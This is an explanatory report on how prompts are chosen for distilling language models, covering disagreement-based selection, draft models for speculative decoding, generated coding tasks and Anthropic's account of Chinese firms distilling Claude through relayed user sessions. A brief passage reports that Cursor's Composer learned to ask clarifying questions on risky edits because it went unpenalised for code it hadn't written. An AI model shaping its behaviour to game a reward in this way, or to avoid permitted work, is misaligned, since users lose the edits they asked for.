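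Jung and colleagues compared the answers of a teacher with 235 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion on 139,000 questions about charts and documents. For 69% of the questions, the two models had the same distribution over answers. The researchers then trained students on sets of 500 to 10,000 questions, matched for diversity, where the two distributions were either the same or different. The first 500 questions raised the average score by about one point in both cases. Beyond that, students improved only if they were trained on questions where the distributions differed, and they kept improving up to the largest set.

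Discarding the questions that show no gap between teacher and student narrows the collection, because the student's errors tend to cluster in a few kinds of question. Jung and colleagues therefore used existing questions as seeds for new ones. After a first round of generation, they showed the teacher pairs of answers in which it had succeeded and the student had failed, and asked it to name the skill the student lacked, such as reading values off a logarithmic scale. The teacher then wrote more questions that required these skills. In this second round, 57% of the questions exposed a gap, compared with 31% of the original questions.

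The final collection, DeltaPrompts, has 200,000 questions. Training on it raised the student's average score from 67.9 to 72.9 on charts and documents, and from 46.9 to 54.1 on photographs and other detailed images. Training on just 10,000 of these questions also worked better than training on 10,000 of the original ones, so the improvement wasn't only due to having more data. Adding 10,000 questions without a gap made the result worse.

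DeltaPrompts also worked for a different pair of models. With a teacher and student from the GLM family, 154,000 of the 200,000 questions still revealed a gap between the two, and training on them improved the student on every test. How well prompts work may therefore depend less on the pair of models than the experiment with mathematics and code teachers suggests. However, the Qwen and GLM teachers are both general-purpose models, so they may have similar strengths over their students.

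*Beyond Prompt Count* gives a reason to be cautious about choosing prompts by disagreement. With JustRL as the teacher, it compared eight ways of picking 48 problems from 2,304 DeepMath candidates. Random selection had the best average over four tests, at 37.6. Choosing the problems with the largest disagreement gave 36.95, and choosing those the student most often failed gave 36.9, although Hou and colleagues advise choosing hard problems. The most elaborate method took about 48 GPU hours and gave 37.3. In two other pairs of models, the best selection method beat random selection by 0.3 and 0.9 points, but the best method was different in each pair.

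These results don't necessarily conflict. The DeepMath candidates were all difficult, so most may have had a gap, and removing the useless prompts from a pool is different from keeping only the most extreme ones. Extreme prompts may also resemble each other. Jung and colleagues found that questions the teacher answered inconsistently made the student worse, so a large disagreement doesn't always mean a prompt is useful.

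### How Ask-to-Distill scores a question

Sun and colleagues try to write useful questions from the start. Their method, Ask-to-Distill, trains a question generator for one teacher and student. The generator begins as a copy of the student and gets a fixed instruction to invent a difficult problem, without any seeds. The student answers each question, and the method scores the question using the teacher's probabilities at each token of that answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

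At each position t in the student's answer, the method lists the 16 most likely next tokens for each model. Call the student's list A and the two lists combined U. Then

$$\delta_t = \sum_{v \in U} \bar{p}_T(v) \log \frac{\bar{p}_T(v)}{\bar{p}_S(v)}, \qquad \omega_t = \sum_{v \in A} p_T(v), \qquad s_t = \min\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)\omega_t$$

The probabilities p come from the teacher T and the student S, and a bar marks probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 over the combined list U. The disagreement δ is the forward KL divergence over U. The compatibility ω is the probability the teacher gives to tokens the student was already considering. To get the token's score s, the method divides δ by a reference value, caps the result at 1, and multiplies it by ω. The reference value is the 95th percentile of δ on 200 questions from the untrained generator.

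In one of the paper's examples, the student is counting arrangements of letters in which B and S must stay together. It gives the number of items to arrange as three, when there are four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three words are possible at this point and each list holds two words instead of 16.

| Next word | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| three | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| four | 0.3 | 0.7 |
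| five | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The student's list is "three" and "four", and the teacher's is "four" and "five", so the combined list has all three words and no rescaling is necessary. The disagreement is

$$\delta = 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.179 + 0.593 + 0.139 = 0.553$$

The teacher gives the student's two words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, so the compatibility is their sum, 0.8. With a reference value of 2, the score is (0.553 / 2) × 0.8, or about 0.22.

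Now suppose the teacher gives "five" a probability of 0.9, "four" 0.06 and "three" 0.04. The disagreement more than triples, to 1.77, but the compatibility falls to 0.1 because "five" isn't on the student's list. The low score of 0.09 marks a poor opportunity to learn, because the later distillation step adjusts only the tokens on the student's list. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that training on the shared tokens gives nearly all of the benefit.

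### From token scores to a reward

The reward for a question combines the scores of all L tokens in the student's answer:

$$R = \Big(1 - 0.3\,\frac{L}{7168}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{c}{64}\Big)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\sum_{t=1}^{L} s_t$$

Dividing by the square root of L is a compromise between adding up the scores, which would favour questions with long answers, and averaging them, which would ignore how much there is to learn in total. The first bracket further reduces the reward for long answers, by up to 30% at the limit of 7,168 tokens.

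The second bracket discourages repetition. The generator writes 64 questions at a time, and c is the number of questions in the batch that share a given question's wording, including the question itself. If all 64 are near-copies, each gets a reward of zero. Under the published threshold, questions count as similar only if their wording is almost identical, so differently worded versions of the same problem would largely escape the penalty.

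The student gave wrong answers to both the paper's generated problem about letters and a geometry problem from DAPO-Math-17K. Its answer to the generated problem had 1,241 tokens and a total score of 214, while its answer to the geometry problem had 2,002 tokens and a total score of 234. If neither problem resembled others in its batch, the reward would be about 5.7 for the generated problem and 4.7 for the geometry problem, because the answer to the generated problem has nearly as much total disagreement in far fewer tokens.

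The full procedure has five steps:

1. The generator writes eight groups of eight questions.
2. The original student answers each question once, and the method computes the rewards. Neither the student nor the teacher changes at this stage.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write questions that scored above their group's average. Steps 1 to 3 repeat 60 times.
4. The trained generator writes 20,000 questions. Filters remove duplicates, fragments and questions with missing context.
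5. The original student goes through ordinary on-policy distillation on the questions that remain.

The generator learns from only 3,840 questions. But the method needs the teacher's token probabilities, so it wouldn't work with a commercial model that returns only text.

### Results of Ask-to-Distill

The first experiment used a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion parameters and further training in mathematics. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

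| Training questions | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 25.7 | 0% |
| Written by the untrained generator | 41.1 | 68% |
| Evol-Instruct | 42.1 | 72% |
| Problem bank (DAPO-Math-17K) | 43.0 | 76% |
| The fifth of the bank with most disagreement | 44.1 | 81% |
| Ask-to-Distill | 46.2 | 90% |
| Teacher | 48.4 | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from distillation itself, since the untrained generator's questions closed two thirds of the gap. Training the generator added 5.1 points. Ask-to-Distill also had the highest average in two other mathematics pairs and in three coding pairs, where it led the problem bank by 1.0 to 5.5 points.

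Sun and colleagues chose when to stop each mathematics run by its score on AMC23, one of the six tests, which could inflate the results. Without AMC23, the lead over the problem bank is 3.6 points in the first pair and 1.9 in the third, both slightly larger than before. In the second pair, it shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.3. That pair's teacher, JustRL, had trained on the same problem bank. One would expect a small lead here if prompts from the teacher's own training are already close to the best available, but three pairs are too few to establish that they are.

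The method's central assumption is that high-scoring questions teach more. To test this, the researchers gave the student one training step on each of 1,500 problems from the bank and measured how much closer it came to the teacher on other problems. This improvement had a correlation of 0.75 with the average token score, which fell to 0.40 after controlling for other features of the questions, such as the length of the answers. Students trained on the highest-scoring fifth of the bank averaged 43.1, compared with 41.1 for the lowest-scoring fifth.

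Disagreement alone predicted learning almost as well, with a correlation of 0.73, but leaving compatibility out of the generator's reward lowered the score on one competition test by 6.2 points. This may be because ordinary problems rarely produce large disagreements outside the student's list, while a generator trained to maximise disagreement learns to produce problems that do.

In a coding experiment, questions from a copy of the student trained to write them worked better than questions from the stronger but untrained teacher. Repeating the whole procedure with the improved student for two more rounds raised the average only from 40.5 to 41.0.

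### Problem banks and user requests

The "real" questions in Sun and colleagues' comparisons come from a mathematics question bank, a coding collection and a benchmark's training tasks. Jung and colleagues and *Beyond Prompt Count* also used existing collections, so none of these results shows an advantage over user traffic.

The test closest to user requests is τ²-Bench, in which a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Ask-to-Distill scored 41.9, compared with 40.4 for the benchmark's own training tasks and 37.3 for questions from the untrained generator. The 1.5-point lead over the training tasks is small for a test with 100 tasks, even with four attempts at each. GPT-4o-mini played the customers, and simulated customers tend to be more patient and explicit than real ones.

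These results might also not carry over for a more basic reason. In the notation of the earlier bound, the loss in use is the sum of q(x)ℓ(x), where q(x) is how often users send request x and ℓ(x) is how far the student is from the teacher on it. Answer divergence and Ask-to-Distill look for prompts with a large ℓ(x), but neither accounts for q(x). Ignoring q(x) matters little if everything the student learns transfers to other requests, as much of it seems to in mathematics. If it doesn't, a generator could find prompts with a large ℓ(x) that users never send.

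The filters make this more likely. Jung and colleagues told their generator to avoid questions that are ambiguous or have no objective answer, and Ask-to-Distill rejects questions with missing context. Both rules make sense for reasoning problems, but they would exclude a message such as "still broken", as would *Magpie*'s clarity filter.

A developer with user logs could use the same idea without these filters. It could have both models reply to a sample of logged requests, with the earlier turns of each conversation included, and train mainly on the requests where the replies differ in substance. This could make the training set much smaller. The sample would give an estimate of q(x), and comparing the replies would give an estimate of ℓ(x).

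## Small models built for one product or task

A product with a single purpose, such as completing code or answering biology questions, receives a narrow range of requests, which its developer can record. Training one small model on the recorded requests and another on generated ones shows how much using real requests helps. The closest experiments to this use draft models, small students that only predict their teacher's next tokens.

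### How speculative decoding works

A large language model is slow partly because it runs its whole network once for every token. Speculative decoding reduces the number of runs by using a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead. The large model, called the target, checks all the guesses in one run. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token. The draft model then starts guessing again from there. In distillation terms, the target is the teacher and the draft model is the student.

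Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the rule for accepting a guess. If the draft model gives token x a probability of p_S(x) and the target gives it p_T(x), the target accepts x with probability min(1, p_T(x)/p_S(x)). Averaged over the tokens the draft model might propose, the acceptance rate is

$$\alpha = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\right) = \sum_x \min\big(p_S(x), p_T(x)\big) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|p_S(x) - p_T(x)\big|$$

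The acceptance rate is 1 when the two distributions are identical and falls as they move apart. In the ice-cube example, the teacher gave "melt" 0.9 and "remain" 0.1 while the student gave each 0.5, so the target would accept 0.5 + 0.1, or 60%, of the guesses. The rule doesn't change the target's distribution over answers, so a badly matched draft model slows the service down but doesn't make its answers worse.

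If every guess has the same chance α of acceptance and the draft model makes k guesses at a time, each check produces an average of

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With five guesses, that is 2.4 tokens at an acceptance rate of 60% and 3.7 at 80%. The gain in speed is smaller because guessing also takes time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Speculative Decoding*, paired a target of 33 billion parameters with a draft model of 1.1 billion. The pair ran 1.28 times as fast as the target alone at 50% acceptance and 2.01 times as fast at 80%. With a smaller pair, 50% acceptance was slightly slower than using no draft model.

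A company can record the acceptance rate on every live request without needing a judge or a correct answer. The average over a day's traffic measures how closely the student matches its teacher on the prompts people sent that day, and therefore how much covariate shift hurts the service.

Artificial test prompts can give a very misleading acceptance rate. *SPEED-Bench* (2026) examines the common practice of measuring speed with random tokens. The target model often responds to them with a stock reply, saying that the text seems to be a jumble of languages, followed by a request for clarification. The draft model can easily predict this reply, so the acceptance rate is much higher than it would be with real requests.

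### Draft models that learn from requests

Most early draft models stayed fixed once a service was running. Liu and colleagues updated theirs on the requests the service received. Whenever the target model rejected a token proposed by the draft model, their system stored both models' probabilities for that position. After every eight requests, it trained the draft model on these stored errors.

To simulate a change in traffic, the researchers sent 2,000 prompts from each of four public datasets, one dataset after another. Acceptance dropped each time the dataset changed but recovered quickly, and it came to match or exceed that of fixed draft models trained in advance on 70 to 100% as much data from each dataset.

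The same study also used real conversations from the LMSYS site, collected over four months. Using a separate draft model for each of five topics raised acceptance by 0.1 to 0.2 compared with one model for all of them. Some of this gain may come from having five times as many parameters. But a gain would also be expected because a student with 160 million parameters is too small to match a teacher with 7 billion on everything. *MemSpec* (2026) reports a similar advantage for specialised models with 400 million parameters. Choosing the best one for each dataset raised a normalised acceptance measure by an average of 40.3% over a general draft model.

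When Liu and colleagues trained draft models in advance, the target model's answers worked better as training data than the draft model's own. On database queries, the acceptance rate rose from 0.28 to 0.76 with the target's answers and to 0.62 with the draft model's. On-policy training usually helps by teaching a student to recover from its mistakes. A draft model needs this less because the target corrects each wrong guess before it can lead to others.

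On-policy training is also hard to set up for many newer draft models. According to *Draft-OPD* (2026), these models can't write a full answer alone and tend to produce meaningless repetition. The finding that eight or sixteen prompts are enough came from student models that wrote long answers themselves, so it may not apply to draft models.

### Recorded queries and synthetic ones

*Training Domain Draft Models for Speculative Decoding* (Hong, Raju and colleagues, 2025) compared past user queries with the alternatives available to a developer who has none. The draft model was a Llama with 1 billion parameters. The target models had 8 billion parameters each and specialised in biology, Chinese or function calling (writing structured requests to other software). For each specialism, the researchers measured acceptance on 1,000 prompts held out from training.

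The researchers report that synthetic prompts achieved 80 to 93% of the performance of historical user queries. However, only the Chinese queries came from users, who had sent them as single messages to WildChat. For biology and function calling, they split a public dataset in two and treated one part as past queries and the other as new ones.

The synthetic prompts came from *Magpie*'s method, in which the target model writes user messages without seeds. For function calling, the researchers tested a related public dataset instead. For each training set, the table shows the acceptance rate with the better of two learning rates.

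| | Chinese chat | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.5% | 60.3% |
| After training on substitute prompts | 33.2% (19,000 from Magpie) | 72.1% (20,000 from a related dataset) |
| After training on prompts from the same source as the test | 36.7% (19,000 from WildChat) | 82.6% (2,000) |
| Substitute's share of the final rate | 90% | 87% |
| Substitute's share of the gain | 51% | 53% |

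The 90% figure for Chinese overstates how well the synthetic prompts worked, because the draft model had already reached 80% of the final rate before any training. Magpie's prompts produced about half as much improvement as WildChat's. A run that apparently used only 2,000 WildChat prompts reached 33.6%, slightly better than the run with 19,000 Magpie prompts.

The Chinese comparison is one of the cleaner ones in the field because it used the same teacher, student and number of prompts throughout. The test prompts came from the same service as the user prompts, which would be unfair in a test of general ability but is appropriate when the goal is to serve that traffic. However, a random split of WildChat may have put near-copies of some prompts in both the training and test sets. A stricter experiment would train on one month's requests and test on the next month's.

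Magpie's disadvantage was larger in biology. Hong and colleagues explain that the biology target model was specialised in medicine, so it mostly generated prompts about diagnosis and treatment, while the test covered biology in general. A developer could probably have recovered some of the loss by prompting the target model to generate questions on a list of biological topics.

### Updating a draft model while the service runs

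Developers commonly start with synthetic prompts. *Carryover Drafting* (2026), for example, trains its draft models on 500,000 prompts from UltraChat and Magpie, following a public AWS recipe. Several newer systems then keep training the draft model on the requests they receive.

In *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training*, Wang, Bie and colleagues (2026) argue that a draft model only needs to match its target on the requests a service is currently receiving. Their system, Aurora, collects the draft model's accepted and rejected guesses, trains a copy of the model on them, and swaps in the new version without interrupting the service.

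In one test, Aurora started with a draft model with random parameters and sent it a shuffled stream of 40,000 prompts. Its average acceptance length, the number of tokens gained per check, reached 3.08, compared with 2.63 for a fixed draft model trained on more than 200,000 other examples. When the prompts arrived one subject at a time, the new model reached 2.46 after about 10,000 requests, compared with 2.57 for the fixed one. A smaller amount of matching data therefore worked better than a larger general set only while the mix of requests stayed stable.

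In *TIDE*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how much speed updating adds for different kinds of request. The table gives speed relative to using no draft model, with the service handling one request at a time.

| Requests | Fixed draft model | Updated draft model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.59 | 1.66 |
| Code | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| Science | 1.29 | 1.46 |
| Conversations from ShareGPT | 1.30 | 1.42 |

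With 64 requests at once, updating raised the speed on conversations only from 1.14 to 1.16. Park and colleagues attribute the small gain to the many plausible next words in conversation, so any draft model will often predict the wrong one.

Updating made the most difference when training had missed a whole type of request. A draft model trained on English slowed the service to 0.70 to 0.86 times its normal speed on Korean, Arabic, Chinese and French prompts. After updates, the service ran at 1.08 to 1.11 times normal speed. A developer could have avoided this particular problem without logs by counting the languages its customers use and generating prompts in them.

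Both teams built their streams from public datasets, though they call them traffic. The non-English prompts in *TIDE* are versions of the synthetic Alpaca set. These experiments show the value of matching training prompts to the requests a model receives, whether or not those requests come from people.

Baseten runs models for other businesses. In its *Live draft model training for speculative decoding*, training a draft model on live customer requests raised acceptance of its proposed tokens by a median of 20%, and by more than 100% for some customers with very uniform requests. Baseten doesn't compare this with training on synthetic prompts made for the same customers, so some of the gain might be possible without real requests.

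Together AI's ATLAS system pairs a large fixed draft model with a small one that learns from live traffic. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) argues that such updates help only when a new request resembles earlier ones. If so, recent logs would help most in products whose users keep making similar requests.

### Distilling from stored product requests

AWS's Bedrock service lets companies distil a large teacher model into a smaller one for their own product. According to AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock*, a customer can create training data by supplying prompts for the teacher to answer or by using invocation logs, which record the calls its product has already made to a model. When the teacher writes new answers, Bedrock also applies what AWS calls data synthesis techniques to improve them.

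Customers who supply prompts can include some of their own answers, which AWS calls golden examples, to guide the teacher. By writing a few, a company can show the style it wants without answering every prompt itself.

Customers who use logs can let Bedrock read only the prompts or the answers as well, according to AWS's *Prepare your training datasets for distillation*. Reusing the answers means the teacher doesn't have to write them again. But Bedrock reads them only if the chosen teacher wrote them, according to AWS's *Submit a model distillation job in Amazon Bedrock*, so a company that wants to learn from a newer teacher can use only the prompts. Customers can also filter the logs by labels attached to each request, for instance to train a student for a single feature.

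Logged calls usually include a request's context, because an application sends the model earlier turns, retrieved documents and the product's instructions along with the user's message.

However, a new product has no logs, and an existing one has none for features it hasn't released. Nebius, another cloud company, sells a service for training draft models. Its post *Train the draft model for your workload* says customers can merge their logs with synthetic datasets, which Nebius supplies free for six models because some customers have too few logs. The post recommends a general draft model for early prototypes with highly variable traffic. It is a product announcement and gives no measurements, but Nebius has little reason to understate the benefits of training on customers' data, since it sells that training.

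### Coding tasks made from repositories

A coding agent works from much more than the sentence a developer types. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, lists what its agent receives: general instructions, descriptions of its tools, information about recent files, the user's earlier messages and the current task. The agent also works inside a repository, which holds all of a project's files. It might search the code, open a file, run a test and edit a line, and each result becomes part of the state for the next step.

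To generate a task for such an agent, a trainer therefore needs working software as well as a written request. *SWE-smith* (2025) creates tasks by adding bugs to working repositories. A model changes part of the code, and the change is kept if it breaks a test that used to pass. A model then writes a description of the bug, which the agent is asked to fix. The failing tests stay in the repository, where the agent can run them, so it gets more help than a developer with a vague complaint would usually provide.

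*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) builds its tasks from changes that developers really made. It starts with 6 million proposed changes to 23,000 repositories and filters them down to 1 million. Agents then set up the software, write tests and describe each task, so the requests come from a model even though the underlying work is human.

In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model asked to invent bugs keeps producing familiar ones. They reversed 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 repositories, so that each showed how correct code could become faulty. A 9-billion-parameter model learned from these examples to put new bugs into other code. After 200 attempts on each file, 88% of the usable bugs were still distinct.

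In a second version, the model describes the bug in words and another model then makes the change. Three experienced engineers compared these bugs with real ones and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. They picked the generated bug 61.2% of the time. A perfect imitation would score about 50%, so the engineers may have been favoring bugs that looked typical. Real bugs include strange ones, so a training set without them would miss some of what developers encounter.

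The generated tasks were also hard. Four coding agents solved 17 to 37% of the tasks from the second version, compared with 70 to 97% of the real tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Part of this gap may come from models having memorized fixes for the real tasks. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after finding that leading models could reproduce the correct fixes. The experiments on choosing mathematics problems by difficulty showed that a high failure rate is weak evidence that a task is good for training.

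All of these methods depend on human-written code, but none uses requests to an assistant. A collection of bug fixes is closer to a problem bank than to user traffic.

### Training on developers' sessions

Cursor built a benchmark, CursorBench, from sessions in which its engineers used a coding agent. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median request is only 390 characters long, while the medians for public benchmarks are between 1,185 and 3,055.

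In one example, an engineer pastes an error message, points to part of a file and asks the agent to check the logs. According to the message, an operation failed after three attempts, although the second and third had succeeded. The cause is a fault in the tool that prepares the code to run, and the logs contain unrelated warnings that could mislead the agent. A generator that puts a bug in one function and describes it clearly probably wouldn't produce this task. But the engineers who wrote these requests work at an AI company, and Cursor's customers may write differently.

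These measurements describe the tasks, and Cursor hasn't used them to compare two students. Its Composer 2 model is a poor example of a small student, since it builds on a model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The training tasks ran in simulated versions of Cursor's editor, and their mix reflected the most common uses of the product. Cursor's *Composer* describes a similar approach for the first model in the series, which trained with the product's own search and editing tools.

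Cursor has since also trained Composer on live sessions, a method it first used for Tab, its code autocomplete model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a developer's computer is much easier than simulating the developer. They release a version of Composer, turn users' reactions into rewards, train on them and test the result before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

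In tests with live users, this training modestly improved Composer 1.5. The share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

These gains come from user feedback as well as user prompts, and the feedback probably accounts for most of them. When a developer deletes an edit, the trainer gets information that the request alone doesn't contain. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's output instead, so a company that replays logged sessions through a stronger model, as Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of doing, can ignore how users reacted. Cursor's figures therefore don't show how much a distilled student would gain from the same prompts.

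User feedback can also teach the wrong behaviour. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward because Composer would otherwise have made far fewer edits.

### What carries over to a general assistant

The Chinese experiment probably carries over best, because its prompts were ordinary chat messages on any subject. It gives some reason to expect that prompts from a general assistant's users would help a student match its teacher more closely than the same number of Magpie prompts. But acceptance depends on the exact words the teacher would produce, and an assistant can give an equally good answer in different words. Synthetic prompts might well provide more than half the gain in usefulness.

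Most of the draft models here also have a billion parameters or fewer, so they probably depend more on the mix of prompts than a larger assistant would.

However, draft models are a poor guide to rare situations. If a draft model misunderstands "cancel it pls", the target model corrects it and the user waits a fraction of a second longer. A distilled assistant works without its teacher, so it might cancel the wrong order. Such requests also account for few of the tokens in the average acceptance rate, so a service could report an excellent rate even if its draft model gets all of them wrong.

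A general assistant would also need many more logs. Two thousand examples were enough for function calling, where the outputs follow a rigid structure, as Hong and colleagues point out. Two thousand requests to a general assistant would be spread over recipes, essays, legal questions and broken code, with perhaps a handful of each less common kind.

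## How AI developers obtain user prompts

A company that needs hundreds of thousands of user requests can record its own product's traffic, buy someone else's logs or download a public collection. Its choice is evidence of what its staff believe about prompts, but much weaker evidence of which prompts train better student models, because the staff may be wrong or may have reasons unrelated to the student's performance.

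Developers rarely explain where their prompts come from. The fullest account is in Anthropic's misuse report of September 10, 2026, in which the company accused seven Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude without permission and described where several of them got their prompts.

### User requests sent to Claude

Xiaomi, a phone maker, also develops models called MiMo. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved users' requests to MiMo together with MiMo's answers, then sent these sessions, many of which involved coding, to Claude to generate training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi passed Claude's answers on to its users. The campaign involved more than 400,000 exchanges over 20 days in March and April, but that figure may include other uses of Claude, such as judging answers.

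Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded live requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. At the ten-day rate, forwarded requests would make up about 12% of that total, so most of Moonshot's prompts may have come from other sources.

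DeepSeek was more selective, relaying requests from only some of the people who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. It too collected exchanges for training.

Two other companies obtained conversations that people had knowingly started with American models. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that gave people access to Claude and logged what they typed. MiniMax appears to have started such a service itself. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect exchanges for training, although reselling access could also be profitable.

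Relayed and replayed sessions give a student model different training data. The user's second message responded to Claude's first answer when Moonshot relayed a conversation, but to MiMo's when Xiaomi replayed one. In a replayed conversation, the user might therefore be complaining about a mistake Claude never made. Feuer and Hegde's WildChat conversations had the same problem. This mismatch may be one reason Xiaomi had Claude turn long conversations into tidier exchanges.

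### Prompts from other sources

Some of the same companies also used prompts that did not come from customers. In February 2026, Anthropic described earlier campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The campaigns relied on large numbers of crafted prompts aimed at a few skills, mainly coding, tool use and reasoning. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, and Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times.

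DeepSeek also gave Claude politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders, and asked for versions that would be safe under censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its models to steer conversations away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek wrote prompts to elicit a particular behaviour instead of waiting for users to supply them.

Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, did something similar for computer security. According to Anthropic's September report, its researchers used public datasets of software vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed system. A leading model from another American company solved the challenges, and Claude mostly graded the answers. Such challenges are closer to a problem bank than to user traffic. A program can also check their results, and synthetic prompts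 have done best in experiments on tasks of that kind.

Even Xiaomi supplemented data from its users with conversations in which Claude imitated both a developer and the model helping them.

The table shows what Anthropic says about each company's prompts and the number of exchanges it attributes to them.

| Company | Source of prompts | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not stated | over 151 million | May to July |
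| Moonshot | partly customers' requests | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | partly requests from coding users | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | partly public vulnerability datasets | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | users' saved sessions and conversations written by Claude | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | partly transcripts bought from vendors | not stated | not stated |
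| MiniMax | apparently customers of its reselling service | not stated | not stated |

Alibaba's campaign accounts for about 80% of the exchanges in the table. Anthropic says it concentrated on software engineering, work by agents and other long tasks, and helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the prompts came from users, problem banks or a generator, so the campaign gives no evidence for either side.

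The totals also aren't counts of training prompts. Most of Zhipu's exchanges, for example, were requests to clean up data it had already collected.

### China's denial and Anthropic's interest

Two days before Anthropic's report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said six companies had distilled American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Unlike Anthropic's list of seven, theirs includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

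China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson calls distillation a common practice that American companies also use, and accuses the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power. The ministry made this statement on September 9, the day before Anthropic published its report. It was replying to US officials, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) also indicates, so the statement doesn't answer the allegation about user data.

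Anthropic has reason to emphasise the scale and harm of the campaigns. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports American export controls on advanced chips. In February, it argued that distillation makes Chinese developers' progress look more independent than it is, and that the attacks strengthen the case for those controls. It has less reason to misdescribe the prompts, although the claim that companies exposed their own customers' data makes the accusation more serious.

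### Why a company might use its customers' requests

The companies may believe that a student model learns more from user prompts than from generated ones. They may also use user prompts because a company with a product already has its customers' requests for free. Bought transcripts also include Claude's answers, so the buyer doesn't have to query Claude. A reseller is in an even better position because its customers pay for the answers.

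Moonshot and DeepSeek may have had another motive for forwarding requests to Claude, which was to give customers better answers than their own models would have given. The training data may have been a by-product. DeepSeek's focus on people using coding tools fits this explanation, because they would quickly notice bad code, but it fits equally well with a plan to collect coding data.

Xiaomi's case best distinguishes between these explanations. Its users apparently never received Claude's answers, so the data wasn't a by-product of serving them. The saved sessions contained MiMo's answers, so Xiaomi still had to get new ones from Claude. It could have sent Claude generated prompts, but it replayed user sessions instead, which suggests its staff thought the sessions were at least as useful as anything they could generate cheaply.

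The sessions were also convenient. For ordinary chat, that would hardly matter, because prompts are easy to generate. Coding sessions are harder to imitate because they can include a real project's files and error messages. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct developers' environments from the transcripts. Xiaomi may therefore have valued the sessions more for the software in them than for how people phrased their requests.

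Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi ran and then extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to collect developers' sessions. Most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending. If Anthropic is right, Xiaomi paid to run the model in order to get the prompts, which would be the clearest sign in any of these cases that a developer values user prompts in themselves. But free trials are ordinary marketing, and the timing would also fit if Xiaomi decided to use its logs only after they had built up.

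Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were sending crafted prompts, and in September that all three were collecting user conversations. The companies may have learned that user prompts work better. The change may also partly reflect what Anthropic was able to detect, because it sees only the requests that reach Claude and recognises only some of those as distillation.

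Companies may choose prompts more carefully if they can get fewer answers from the teacher. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence that new defences have reduced the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. A company whose supply fell from a million answers to 50,000 would need to use most of them on requests its student can't already handle.

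### What carries over from the exchanges

Anthropic's own research provides some evidence that prompts need not match the student's eventual use. It found that distilling a frontier model can help a student reach dangerous capabilities in biology or computer security even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the student picking up general reasoning ability, which improves its performance on nearly every task. It also found that large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use required fewer exchanges than the companies had collected.

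This agrees with experiments in which student models improved at science after training on coding problems. It also means that the size of the campaigns is a poor guide to how many prompts a student needs. But Anthropic gives no details of the students, the number of exchanges or the tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement carried over from other subjects. "Little" about biology also implies some, and in the three-type example a small number of relevant prompts made a large difference. A student may also have learned plenty of biology in pre-training and needed only to reason better about it.

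Anthropic says that its safeguards, unlike these capabilities, do not transfer to distilled models. In February, it had said only that distilled models were unlikely to retain them. Some of the protection cannot transfer because it comes from separate classifiers that block dangerous requests before Claude answers, and their decisions never appear in the student model's training data.

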